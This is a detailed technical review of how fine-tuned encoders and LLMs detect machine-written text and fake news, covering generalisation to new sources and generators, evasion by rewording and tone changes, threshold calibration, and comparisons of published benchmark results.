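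The study built a dataset of about 20,000 texts for each of six small LLMs. It fine-tuned three encoders (RoBERTa-large, a compressed RoBERTa and ELECTRA-large) on text from three of the LLMs and tested them on all six. It set the cut-off for flagging a text so that at most 5% of the human articles were wrongly flagged.

ELECTRA did best. When trained on text from the LLM Mistral, it detected 93% of posts by Zephyr, an LLM that was not in its training data and whose posts were hard for all the detectors to identify. An ELECTRA trained on text from three LLMs detected 95%. Five hundred characters, or roughly 80 English words, are evidently enough for an encoder to detect LLM-written posts if it was trained on similar texts. Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero, which need no training on the data, detected 86% and 88%.

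Some detectors seem to do worse on short posts. In RAID, a large benchmark of machine-written text, Fast-DetectGPT and OpenAI's smaller RoBERTa detector each caught 99% of machine-written news. On the 500-character posts, they caught 86% and 57%, respectively. Text length may explain part of the drop, but the outlet, prompts and exact LLM also differed.

Human text from another outlet caused a much bigger problem than length did. The researchers ran the detectors on 10,000 human-written BBC articles, and the share they wrongly flagged as machine-written follows from the accuracy figures:

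| Detector | CNN text wrongly flagged | BBC text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, trained on Mistral text | 4% | 32% |
| ELECTRA, trained on text from three LLMs | 6% | 40% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 19% | 24% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 5% | 5% |
| GPTZero | 7% | 10% |

Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues think the main difference between the outlets is American versus British English. The two ELECTRA models had the highest detection rates on machine text and by far the largest rise in false alarms. They seem to have learned CNN's style and treated departures from it as signs of machine writing. Fast-DetectGPT was not trained on CNN's articles, and its false alarms did not rise.

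### Tests on posts of nine words

Most social media posts are much shorter than 500 characters. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) contains 472,097 texts in 22 languages from five platforms. Humans wrote about 58,000 of them, and each of seven LLMs generated roughly as many by paraphrasing the human posts three times. Fine-tuned detectors could readily be trained on such texts, but the results depended on which platform the training data came from. This resembles the CNN and BBC result, with platforms instead of outlets.

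MultiSocial has no news articles, so it can't be used to compare them with posts. In CEAID, Macko and Kopal combined MultiSocial's posts in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian with news in the same languages from another dataset. They trained every detector on the same number of texts, split evenly between news and posts and between human and machine text. The test set had 250 texts for each combination of language, author and domain. For each detector, the table gives the AUC of the best combination of training languages.

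| Detector | News | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (multilingual), fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.941 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.951 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.849 | 0.762 |
| LLM-Deviation | 0.706 | 0.805 |
| BLOOMZ-3B detector | 0.563 | 0.763 |

All four fine-tuned models did worse on posts, and the differences are larger than they look. The multilingual DeBERTa's AUC of 0.994 on articles means that it ranks a random human article above a random machine one in about 0.6% of pairs. It makes this error in 5.2% of pairs of posts, nearly nine times as often. Of the six detectors that Macko and Kopal did not fine-tune, three did better on posts. One of those, LLM-Deviation, involves no training, so its result can't be due to an unlucky choice of training data.

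Human-written news texts averaged 796 characters (115 words), while human-written posts averaged 67 characters (9 words). The news texts were only about 1.6 times as long as the short posts in the CNN experiment. The two studies' results are consistent if detection gets much harder only below a few hundred characters, though the studies tested different languages, LLMs and detectors.

Length was also a possible shortcut in CEAID, because Macko and Kopal did not cut the texts to equal lengths. Gemini's posts averaged 435 characters, more than six times the human average, so a detector could have caught many of them by their length. OPT-IML wrote the shortest texts in both domains, and all four fine-tuned models found it the hardest LLM to detect. Its short texts may have given the detectors less evidence, but OPT-IML may also have been harder to detect for other reasons.

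### Why the F3 result went the other way

The F3 study measured veracity, and its encoder results do not show that longer texts are easier to classify. On early human-written texts, the three encoders that worked averaged 0.79 on articles and 0.88 on posts. The mix of classes explains part of this gap, since only 26% of the articles are fake, compared with 47% of the posts. A detector that got 88% of each class right would score 0.88 on the posts and 0.85 on the articles, so the remaining 0.06 must have another cause.

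Truncation at the encoders' 512-token limit could explain errors on long articles, because it may have removed the passage that made an article false. Lucas and colleagues capped the length of GPT-3.5-turbo's output in their prompts, so LLM-written articles probably fitted the limit more often than human-written ones. Truncation is a poor explanation for the difference between early and late articles, however, because it would affect both alike unless the late ones were much longer.

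The late results are odd because scores fell sharply on LLM-written articles but hardly at all on LLM-written posts. A change of source explains much of this difference. Every late text derives from an item on PolitiFact or Snopes. So do 2,365 of the 8,477 early LLM-written posts, which would have put about 1,650 posts from those sites in the training data. None of the 18,340 early LLM-written articles do, because they derive from CoAID and FakeNewsNet. The late test therefore used sources that were in the training data for the post classifiers but not for the article classifiers.

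Familiarity cannot be the full explanation, because the score for human-written posts fell by 0.24 despite the same advantage. The relation between source and label may matter more. The table gives the share of fake texts in each source, calculated from the published counts.

| Texts | Fake, CoAID | Fake, other early source | Fake, late texts | Fall in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 5% | 40% (FakeNewsNet) | 54% | 0.22 (without CT-BERT) |
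| LLM articles | 47% | 89% (FakeNewsNet) | 88% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Human posts | 39% | 65% (PolitiFact, Snopes) | 70% | 0.24 |
| LLM posts | 59% | 59% (PolitiFact, Snopes) | 59% | 0.01 to 0.02 |

In three of the four groups, a classifier could improve its early score by working out which source a text came from. This would not have helped with the LLM-written posts, because 59% of the texts from each source were fake. Those posts were also the only group whose scores held up. A classifier trained on them had to find a feature that worked for both COVID-19 and politics. Traces of the prompt would have worked, since GPT-3.5-turbo received the same prompts throughout.

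For the LLM-written articles, the classifiers could instead learn that political stories are usually fake. The late articles are mostly political. If a classifier correctly labeled 158 of the 163 fakes but only 10 of the 23 true articles, its macro-F1 would be 0.74, which is within the range of the published averages. Under this explanation, the late articles were harder because true political stories looked like the fakes in the training data, and article length had little to do with it. The explanation is only plausible, because it rests on a pattern in four groups from one study, and one group has very few true articles.

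The style of the posts probably helped too. All three prompts for fake versions include instructions for GPT-3.5-turbo to use sensational or controversial elements, and the prompts for paraphrases do not. In one published example, the original is a true post about the politician Blake Masters, who supported a 15-week abortion bill. When prompted for a subtle fake, GPT-3.5-turbo kept the post's facts and added that the bill was an attack on women's rights and "outrageous and unacceptable". The filter discarded this version because it contained nothing false, but versions with the same tone and an altered fact would have passed.

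Three or four angry words make up a much larger share of a 30-word post than of a 500-word article, so they are probably a stronger cue in posts. The cue is imperfect, however, because GPT-3.5-turbo also added "ALERT!", emojis and hashtags to at least one paraphrase of a true post. Testing the trained encoders on late posts with the emojis, hashtags and emotional phrases removed would show how much the encoders relied on them.

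Lucas and colleagues also used LLMs as detectors without training them on any of these collections, so the detectors could not learn which source went with which label. They concluded that LLMs do better on long articles than on short posts. GPT-3.5-turbo did better on articles in early human-written text, averaging 0.66 on articles and 0.55 on posts, but on late human-written text it scored 0.72 and 0.71. LLaMA-2's scores on articles and posts were within 0.01 of each other in both periods. These figures are too inconsistent to show that length affects veracity detection.

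### How to isolate length

A cleaner experiment would use the same stories at every length. Researchers could collect long articles from many sources and cut each one to 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens. These lengths all fit within the encoders' limit, so the encoders would not truncate the texts further. Human and machine texts would have the same length in each group, as in the CNN experiment. Rerunning that experiment with other character limits would be enough to answer the question for provenance.

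Veracity requires more care, because cutting an article can remove the falsehood and make the label wrong. The false statement should therefore come within the first 25 tokens, and a fact-checker should confirm the label of the shortest version. Two sets of fakes would separate length from the amount of falsehood:

- one false statement per text, whatever its length;
- one false statement in every 25 tokens, so that a 400-token text has 16.

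If scores rise with length only in the second set, longer texts are easier to classify because they contain more false claims. If scores rise in both sets, the classifier is probably using style.

Posts also differ from articles in form, so the researchers would need each story both as a post and as an article opening of the same length. All versions of a story should stay in the same data split. Every source should have the same share of fakes and appear in both the training and test data, or a classifier could again succeed by recognising the source.

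The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a classifier is 90% accurate, a test set of 1,000 texts gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, so each combination of length, form and type of fake would need roughly 1,000 test texts and several training runs.

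## Do the scores hold for new topics, new generators and rewritten text?

A platform that runs a detector can't fix the source, date and generator of its texts as an experiment can. Encoders have performed well on new events covered by publishers in their training data, and on text from a new LLM about subjects they were trained on. They have done much worse on publishers with a different political slant, new kinds of writing, tweets by LLMs fine-tuned to imitate people, and articles whose tone an LLM had changed. Even when a detector still ranks texts fairly well, its old cut-off can flag most of the harmless ones.

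### Topics, publishers and dates

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces misinfo-general, a benchmark for measuring such losses in veracity detection. It contains 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. Each article is labelled according to its publisher's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site. The researchers masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves because these would have revealed the label.

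Their classifier was DeBERTa-v3-base with its pretrained layers frozen. They trained only the classification layers and, very slowly, the token vectors. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of right and wrong verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Random guessing has an MCC of 0 and a perfect classifier has an MCC of 1. MCC is less sensitive than F1 to the proportion of fakes in the data. A detector that catches 80 of 100 fakes and flags 80 of 900 real texts, like the one in the first section's example, has an MCC of 0.58.

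For each row below, the researchers left one kind of article out of the training data, then tested the classifier on that kind. The changes are the published figures, which were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Articles kept for the test | MCC, familiar articles | MCC, test articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection (baseline) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
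| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Other "questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The pandemic introduced new vocabulary but did not lower the classifier's scores, apparently because established publishers covered it much as they covered other topics. Scores fell most when the test set contained a class of publisher that was absent from the training data. Conspiracy sites were an exception. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that their unusual subjects make them easy to spot, whereas "questionable" sources try to resemble reliable ones.

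Age mattered less than it appears to in the table. A classifier trained on 2022 articles scored 0.46 on articles from 2022, 0.46 on those from 2019 and 0.33 on those from 2017. Every classifier trained on another year did badly on the 2017 articles, and scores were higher when the training and test years had more publishers in common. In the F3 study, the late human-written articles differed from the early ones in both date and source, and the change of source may have lowered scores more than the change of date.

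The number of publishers in the training data also matters. When the researchers kept only the most prolific publisher for each label, the score gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to an average of 0.5, even though each training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles. Many smaller datasets take all their real news from one or a few outlets, as the Reuters-based training data in the previous sections did, so high scores on them don't reliably predict performance on other data.

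The benchmark's labels are noisy because reputable publishers sometimes print nonsense and unreliable ones often print accurate news. The researchers read 157 articles and judged only 30 to be probably or certainly not credible, 26 of them from unreliable publishers. Noisy labels therefore account for some of the gap between 0.46 and a perfect score. The encoder's layers were also frozen, so the drop in scores may differ for a fully fine-tuned model.

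Full fine-tuning doesn't seem to remove the problem, at least in provenance detection. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of RoBERTa on several benchmarks, including FAID, where the task is to classify academic text as human, machine or mixed. RoBERTa got 93.7% right on the kinds of text in its training data (student theses and paper abstracts) but 72.7% on essays written for an English language exam.

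On another benchmark, MAGE, they trained RoBERTa on nine kinds of text and tested it on the tenth, holding out each kind in turn. The average AUC was 0.934, not far below the 0.982 when training and test data covered the same kinds of text. But recall at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 80% to 59%, and was lowest, at 27%, on XSum, a collection of BBC news. Recall fell even further when the benchmark changed. A RoBERTa that caught 99.9% of machine-written peer reviews at that false positive rate caught 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE.

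*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports a similar failure on news, where detectors trained on abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57%. Detectors trained on reviews or answers to questions transferred better. Abstracts use far more passive constructions than other texts, which may make them poor examples of human writing to train on.

### Unfamiliar generators

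Changing the generator lowered the same RoBERTa classifier's score much less. On academic text by three families of LLMs missing from its training data, it scored 92.7%, one point below its usual result. With both new generators and exam essays, it scored 67.7%, so the change in subject and type of text accounted for most of the loss.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes the same pattern for encoders trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested on five open-source LLMs. RoBERTa's AUC was between 0.976 and 0.993 on answers to the same set of questions. DeBERTa's AUC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on answers to a different set of questions, regardless of which LLM wrote them. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), a DeBERTa classifier trained on paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and LLaMA reached 98.46% accuracy on text by Claude. If that test contained only machine-written text, the figure is recall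 and doesn't measure false alarms.

Similarity between LLMs probably explains much of this success. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* found that detectors trained on the LLMs Qwen or Solar did badly on text by Llama. Qwen and Solar use the past tense and the pronoun "it" at similar rates, while Llama uses them at different rates.

Operators of veracity detectors have to update them as new LLMs appear. The obvious method is to continue fine-tuning on examples from each new generator. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on BERT in *Catching Chameleons*, using four sets of news that each mix true news with disinformation. The first set has 5,000 human-written articles, followed by sets of between 826 and 1,088 articles each for the LLMs Vicuna, LLaMA and ChatGPT.

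Sequential training makes a model forget because the loss at each stage covers only the newest texts. Suppose some weights help BERT recognise fakes written by Vicuna. When BERT then trains on ChatGPT's texts, the gradient changes those weights to fit those texts. Because the new training data contains no Vicuna texts, the loss doesn't rise when BERT gets worse at recognising Vicuna's fakes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

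The method in *Catching Chameleons*, DELD, leaves BERT's own weights frozen and gives each generator a "soft prompt" instead. This is a series of 12 trainable vectors placed in front of the article's tokens, where they take part in attention like words but correspond to none. For BERT-base that is 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per generator. After training on one generator, DELD freezes its prompt, adds a new one for the next, and keeps all of them in the input:

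input after generator *k* = [prompt *k*; … ; prompt 1; article]

Later training can't overwrite an earlier prompt, but a small classifier on top continues to change, so some forgetting is still possible. At test time, every article receives all the prompts, so there is no need to identify which LLM wrote it.

The table shows accuracy in percent for BERT.

| Training | Human | Vicuna | LLaMA | ChatGPT | Average |
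|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set | 74.09 | 77.29 | 68.97 | 87.21 | 76.89 |
| One model, all sets at once | 77.50 | 71.69 | 69.48 | 87.21 | 76.47 |
| One model, one set after another | 69.62 | 66.27 | 74.65 | 83.11 | 73.40 |
| DELD, separate models | 93.61 | 89.52 | 82.63 | 91.78 | 89.39 |
| DELD, all sets at once | 94.42 | 80.64 | 81.94 | 92.45 | 87.36 |
| DELD, one set after another | 82.71 | 81.93 | 78.87 | 97.26 | 85.19 |

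DELD leads by nearly 12 points in sequential training, but most of that lead must come from something other than reduced forgetting, because DELD also leads by 11 points when all the data are available at once and there is nothing to forget. Compared with separate models, plain BERT loses 3.5 points when trained in sequence and DELD loses 4.2. DELD does forget much less by the paper's own measure, which compares a model's best earlier accuracy on each set with its final accuracy.

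One possible reason for the weak baselines is the learning rate. The paper gives only one, 1e-3, which is reasonable for soft prompts but 20 to 50 times what Devlin and colleagues recommend for fine-tuning BERT. If the baselines were also trained at that rate, they may have lost much of what BERT learned in pretraining.

DELD does seem less sensitive to the order of training. Over four orders its average ranged from 83.4% to 87.1%, and plain BERT's from 67.1% to 78.1%. (For one order the paper lists plain BERT at 69.62%, which is its score on the human-written set and not the average of 73.40%.)

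Every generator in the test was also in the training data, so the experiment shows how to add a known LLM but does not test an unknown one. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an unseen generator in *RADAR*. Their detector retrieves passages to check an article's claims, and they trained it against an LLM that kept improving its fakes in response to criticism. It transferred to the unseen generator better than the systems they compared it with, plausibly because retrieved facts are useful whoever wrote the article.

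### LLMs that imitate people

The generators discussed so far wrote in their usual style, which is probably why detectors could recognise text from LLMs related to those they had trained on. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) studied detection when the LLM has first been fine-tuned on human posts. The paper is about fake grassroots campaigns, in which the posts may well be true but readers are misled about who is posting, so the task is provenance detection.

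Researchers collected 11,000 human-written tweets on 11 contentious subjects, including abortion, Brexit and COVID-19, all from before March 2022. They then had two GPT models and two Llama models write tweets taking the same positions, with and without fine-tuning on human tweets about other subjects. They fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa detector on each generator's output. Accuracy was 99.9% for ordinary GPT-4o and 71.6% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the test tweets were human.

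In practice, nobody would give defenders a private LLM's output to train their detectors on. The next table gives the accuracy of detectors trained on one LLM's tweets and tested on another's. The figures come from a separate set of runs and differ slightly from those above.

| Detector trained on tweets by | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 99.6% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary Llama-3-8B | 97.8% | 50.2% |
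| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 75.7% | 67.0% |

A detector trained on tweets from an ordinary Llama model works well on those from ordinary GPT-4o, as the earlier tests would suggest. On tweets from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, it does no better than chance, and neither does a detector trained on ordinary GPT-4o. Training on another fine-tuned model helps a little. The detectors may fail because ordinary GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, and both differences nearly vanished after fine-tuning. Human readers were no better at recognising the fine-tuned tweets, with an accuracy of 54%.

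Zhou and Zhan (2026) found a similar result in *CrisisFake* for posts about disasters, where false reports of trapped people could send rescuers to the wrong place. An adapted version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote posts from the facts in real ones. Fourteen detector configurations, applied without retraining, had AUCs between 0.402 and 0.517. Retraining the last layer of a detector built for social media, using posts from other disasters, raised its AUC to 0.817, but this gain may partly reflect surface differences between human and machine posts. A classifier given only seven surface features, such as hashtags, punctuation and length, reached an AUC of 0.784 on a comparison of original human posts with factual machine ones. On the same comparison, the retrained detector scored 0.733, which fell to 0.594 once the researchers had evened out the surface differences.

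There is little evidence about recent frontier models. The newest commercial LLMs named in the encoder tests above are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.7 but uses LLMs as the detectors. Opus 4.7 was the hardest generator to classify, with a mean accuracy of 72.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest, at 80%. Newer detectors did better than older ones, but they too did worse on the newest generators. Fine-tuned encoders may behave differently because they learn from labelled samples of the text they have to recognise.

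### Rewording and changes of tone

An LLM can also reword a story that a detector would otherwise recognise. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, used three language models to paraphrase 5,524 real and 5,030 fake posts about COVID-19. BERT's F1 was 0.930 on the human-written posts, 0.922 after rewording by GPT, 0.902 after Llama and 0.877 after Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model. It is unclear from the study whether BERT was trained on any reworded posts, which would make the test easier.

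Paraphrasing with Pegasus lowered BERT's score the most, by 0.05, but it also changed the meaning most, according to an automatic measure of similarity. Some of the paraphrases may no longer have matched their labels, so the drop could overstate how well rewording hides disinformation from the classifier. GPT's paraphrases stayed closest to the originals and lowered BERT's score by less than 0.01.

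Paraphrasing did not lower BERT's F1 on a second dataset, LIAR, which sorts politicians' statements into six degrees of truth. The F1 was 0.232 on the originals and between 0.238 and 0.251 on the paraphrases. This is weak evidence of robustness because BERT classified only 25% of the original statements correctly, little better than the 21% or so it would get by always answering "half true".

Das and Dodge examined a few errors and suspected that rewording had altered the emotional tone of the posts. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested tone directly in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* by telling an LLM to change the sentiment of political and celebrity news articles without changing the facts. They shifted real and fake stories in opposite directions. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. SheepDog is a RoBERTa classifier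 that other researchers had trained on articles rewritten in various publishers' styles, so that it would rely less on style.

| Encoder | Dataset | Original | Tone changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | PolitiFact | 81.33 | 59.82 | 21.51 |
| SheepDog | PolitiFact | 89.92 | 78.44 | 11.48 |
| RoBERTa | GossipCop | 74.05 | 57.96 | 16.09 |
| SheepDog | GossipCop | 77.08 | 70.64 | 6.44 |

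Robust training cut the drop in scores by about half on political news (PolitiFact) and by 60% on celebrity news (GossipCop). The GossipCop figures are more reliable because that test set has 1,584 articles. PolitiFact's has 90, so its margin of error is around ten points.

Part of RoBERTa's loss may come from the rewriting and not the tone, because the study has no control in which the LLM rewords an article without changing its sentiment. Tone is probably the larger factor, though. Plain rewording lowered BERT's score by at most five points in the COVID-19 experiment, and RoBERTa-large in Su, Cardie and Nakov's study did about as well on ChatGPT's versions of stories as on human-written ones. Some labels may also be wrong. A specialist checked ten rewritten articles for each kind of tone and found altered facts in three of the ten negative ones, often in quotations. The test uses negative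 rewrites of real articles and labels them real, but an article with an invented quotation is arguably fake.

SheepDog's gains did not extend to every change of tone. When the LLM gave all the articles a neutral tone, SheepDog scored 82.98 on PolitiFact but 39.63 on GossipCop, where it labelled 93% of the real stories as fake. DeBERTa scored 70.35 on the same GossipCop articles, but the change in its score can't be calculated without a score on the originals. DeBERTa's PolitiFact results can't all be correct, because they combine perfect precision for both classes with an accuracy of 70%.

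Tahmasebi and colleagues' remedy, AdSent, uses an LLM to neutralise the tone of every article, both in training and before classification, so that tone can't predict the label. It scored 89.90 on the original PolitiFact articles and 87.76 on neutral ones. Its classifier is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that an encoder trained the same way would do as well. The balanced training mix in Su, Cardie and Nakov's experiments similarly made authorship useless as a clue.

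### Why the threshold has to move

Suppose a provenance detector gives each text a raw score, the score for "machine" minus the score for "human". On the data its developers used, human texts average −4 and machine texts average 4, each with a standard deviation of 2 and a bell-shaped distribution. To flag no more than 1% of human texts, the developers put the cut-off 2.326 standard deviations above the human average, at −4 + 2.326 × 2 ≈ 0.65. Choosing a cut-off this way is called threshold calibration. The detector then catches 95% of machine texts.

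Now the detector is applied to a new website, where the users' writing style raises the average human score to −1. Machine texts score as before.

| | Cut-off | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.65 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| New website, old cut-off | 0.65 | 20% | 95% | 0.96 |
| New website, new cut-off | 3.65 | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |

The old cut-off produces twenty times as many false alarms. Resetting it restores the intended 1% false-alarm rate, but the detector then misses more than a third of the machine-written texts. The AUC hardly reveals either problem because it depends only on how the detector ranks texts.

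Shen and colleagues' results on MAGE resemble this example, but with a larger shift. RoBERTa gave 99.4% of texts from unfamiliar domains a probability of being machine-written below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of those classifications were correct. A well-calibrated detector would be right at least 95% of the time at that level of confidence. RoBERTa gave 60.4% of human texts a probability of at least 0.95, so a platform that relied on these probabilities would have wrongly flagged most of them.

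In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual DeBERTa on news and social media posts in the standard way, and then again with more human texts, more languages, and machine texts that other software had altered to disguise their origin. For each version, they chose one cut-off by hand to maximise average macro-F1 over four test sets. The cut-offs were 0.999 for the standard version and 0.970 for the robust one, far above the customary 0.5.

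| Test data | Standard: human texts flagged | Standard: machine texts missed | Robust: human texts flagged | Robust: machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, familiar | 1.8% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Social media, familiar | 3.0% | 16.9% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| SemEval, unfamiliar | 37.5% | 7.6% | 13.3% | 25.6% |
| MIX, unfamiliar | 40.2% | 52.0% | 29.6% | 48.9% |

With the same cut-off, the standard detector's false positive rate was 1.8% on one dataset and 40.2% on another. Robust training reduced false positives on both unfamiliar datasets. It also raised AUC from 0.83 to 0.87 on SemEval and from 0.55 to 0.67 on MIX, but lowered it from 0.975 to 0.954 on familiar social media posts. The false positive rates make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Macko and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the test sets.

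On the unfamiliar datasets, no cut-off let the standard version of the detector catch any machine text while keeping false alarms to 5%. Presumably more than 5% of the human texts received the highest possible score, so every cut-off flagged either all of those texts or nothing.

Resetting a cut-off requires recent, reliably labelled texts from the place where the detector will be used. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, the operator scores a sample of harmless texts and sets the cut-off so that 1% of them score above it. With a sample of 1,000, that is ten texts, and the true rate could easily be between 0.4% and 1.6%. For a provenance detector, harmless means human-written. Posts from before 2022 are a convenient source, though their subjects will be out of date. For a veracity detector, someone has to check that each text is true, which is slower and more expensive.

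A small labelled sample can also improve the detector's ranking of texts. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa to adapt quickly, gave it ten human and ten machine examples from each unfamiliar domain, and combined its predictions with those of the original detector. Average recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 59% to 69%. Cross-validation on old data cannot replace such a sample. Zhou and Zhan set their cut-offs on posts from 42 other disaster events, and the best of the fourteen configurations then caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts. These detectors ranked the posts almost at random, so a better cut-off could not have made them useful.

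## How do fine-tuned encoders compare with large language models and human readers?

An operator without fresh labelled texts could skip training and ask an LLM whether a story is true. Fine-tuned encoders have usually beaten these LLMs by 5 to 20 points of macro-F1 on texts from sources the encoders were trained on, but they can lose this advantage on unfamiliar sources. LLMs do much better when given the right documents, and finding those documents is the main difficulty. Human readers seem unable to recognise machine-written news, although the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

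### The F3 comparison of 2023

Lucas and colleagues asked four LLMs whether texts were real or fake, using ten differently worded prompts and no labelled examples (zero-shot classification). GPT-3.5-turbo did best. The table compares its macro-F1, averaged over the ten prompts, with the average of the four encoders. Scores for LLM-written text are averaged over the three levels of rewriting.

| Texts | Fine-tuned encoders | GPT-3.5-turbo |
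|---|---|---|
| Early human articles | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Early human posts | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Early LLM articles | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Early LLM posts | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| **Mean of all early sets** | **0.92** | **0.72** |
| Late human articles | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Late human posts | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Late LLM articles | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Late LLM posts | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| **Mean of all late sets** | **0.77** | **0.68** |

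Lucas and colleagues conclude in the body of their paper that fine-tuned encoders significantly outperform LLMs. Their scores do not support the abstract's claim of "zero-shot superiority" for GPT-3.5-turbo in both periods, because the model outperformed only three older neural networks, which averaged 0.66 on early texts and 0.47 on late ones. The abstract also mislabels GPT-3.5-turbo's mean macro-F1 scores of 68% to 72% as accuracy.

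GPT-3.5-turbo led on late human-written text, the hardest test in the study for the encoders. Its lead was 0.14 on articles, even without CT-BERT's failed run, and 0.07 on posts, both too large to attribute to chance in the choice of test texts. The events in these stories came after GPT-3.5-turbo's training data, so it had to rely on background knowledge, plausibility and tone. But it had never trained on the labels, so the change of source that probably misled the encoders could not mislead it.

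GPT-3.5-turbo's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with scores on late human articles ranging from 0.61 to 0.82. The prompt with the highest mean score on early texts (0.76) scored 0.70 on late texts, where another prompt reached 0.74. An operator would therefore still need some labelled examples to choose a prompt for zero-shot classification.

GPT-3.5-turbo may also have an advantage on the LLM-written texts, because it wrote them and was one of the three LLMs that voted on which to keep.

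LLaMA-2, one of the other LLMs, seemed stable, with a mean of 0.61 on early texts and 0.62 on late ones. But its scores on LLM-written text are identical in the two results tables for all ten prompts and all six types of variant. The tables cover different texts, so sixty matches to four decimal places cannot be a coincidence. The averages printed beneath the two blocks of scores also differ, which is impossible if the scores are the same. Somebody probably copied one block into the wrong table. Only LLaMA-2's scores on human-written text are usable, and we can conclude little from them about its stability.

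### Newer LLMs without access to evidence

*MANTIS* (2026) compares fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with seven open-weight LLMs, the newest being DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The encoders were trained on 360 political articles from PolitiFact or 6,332 celebrity articles from GossipCop, and their scores are averages over ten random seeds. The LLMs were given each article and told to answer "fake" or "real" in one word, so they could neither search nor reason at length.

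The researchers also had GPT-5-mini rewrite each test article in three ways without changing its claims. Fake articles got a mainstream style, a neutral tone, or an opening that stressed their value to the public. Real articles got a tabloid style, a more emotional tone, or wording designed to attract clicks and shares. The table gives macro-F1 in percent on the original articles and on the type of rewrite that lowered the score most.

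| Model | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, worst rewrite | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.6 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa | 89.8 | 80.8 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| DeBERTa | 88.9 | 80.6 | 66.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.7 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.5 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.4 | 56.8 | 53.5 | 49.7 |

The encoders led on both datasets, and their lead grew after the articles were rewritten. The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so the lead of 6 to 9 points over DeepSeek on the original articles could be due to chance. The GossipCop test has 1,584 articles, and the gap there is much too large to be due to chance.

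The LLMs did little better than guessing on celebrity news. On the original GossipCop articles, DeepSeek had an accuracy of 60% and a macro-F1 of 53.5. Because the test set was balanced, these scores are possible only if DeepSeek put nearly nine in ten articles in the same class. A model without search has little evidence for judging whether two actors have separated. The encoders also had little evidence, but they had been trained on thousands of labelled stories from the same collection and could learn what its fake stories tend to be about.

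*MANTIS* also measures the share of correctly classified articles that a detector gets wrong after at least one rewrite. On GossipCop, this rate was 9.6% for DeepSeek and 15% to 18% for the encoders. The lower rate is weak evidence that DeepSeek is more robust, because a detector that gave every article the same answer would have a rate of zero.

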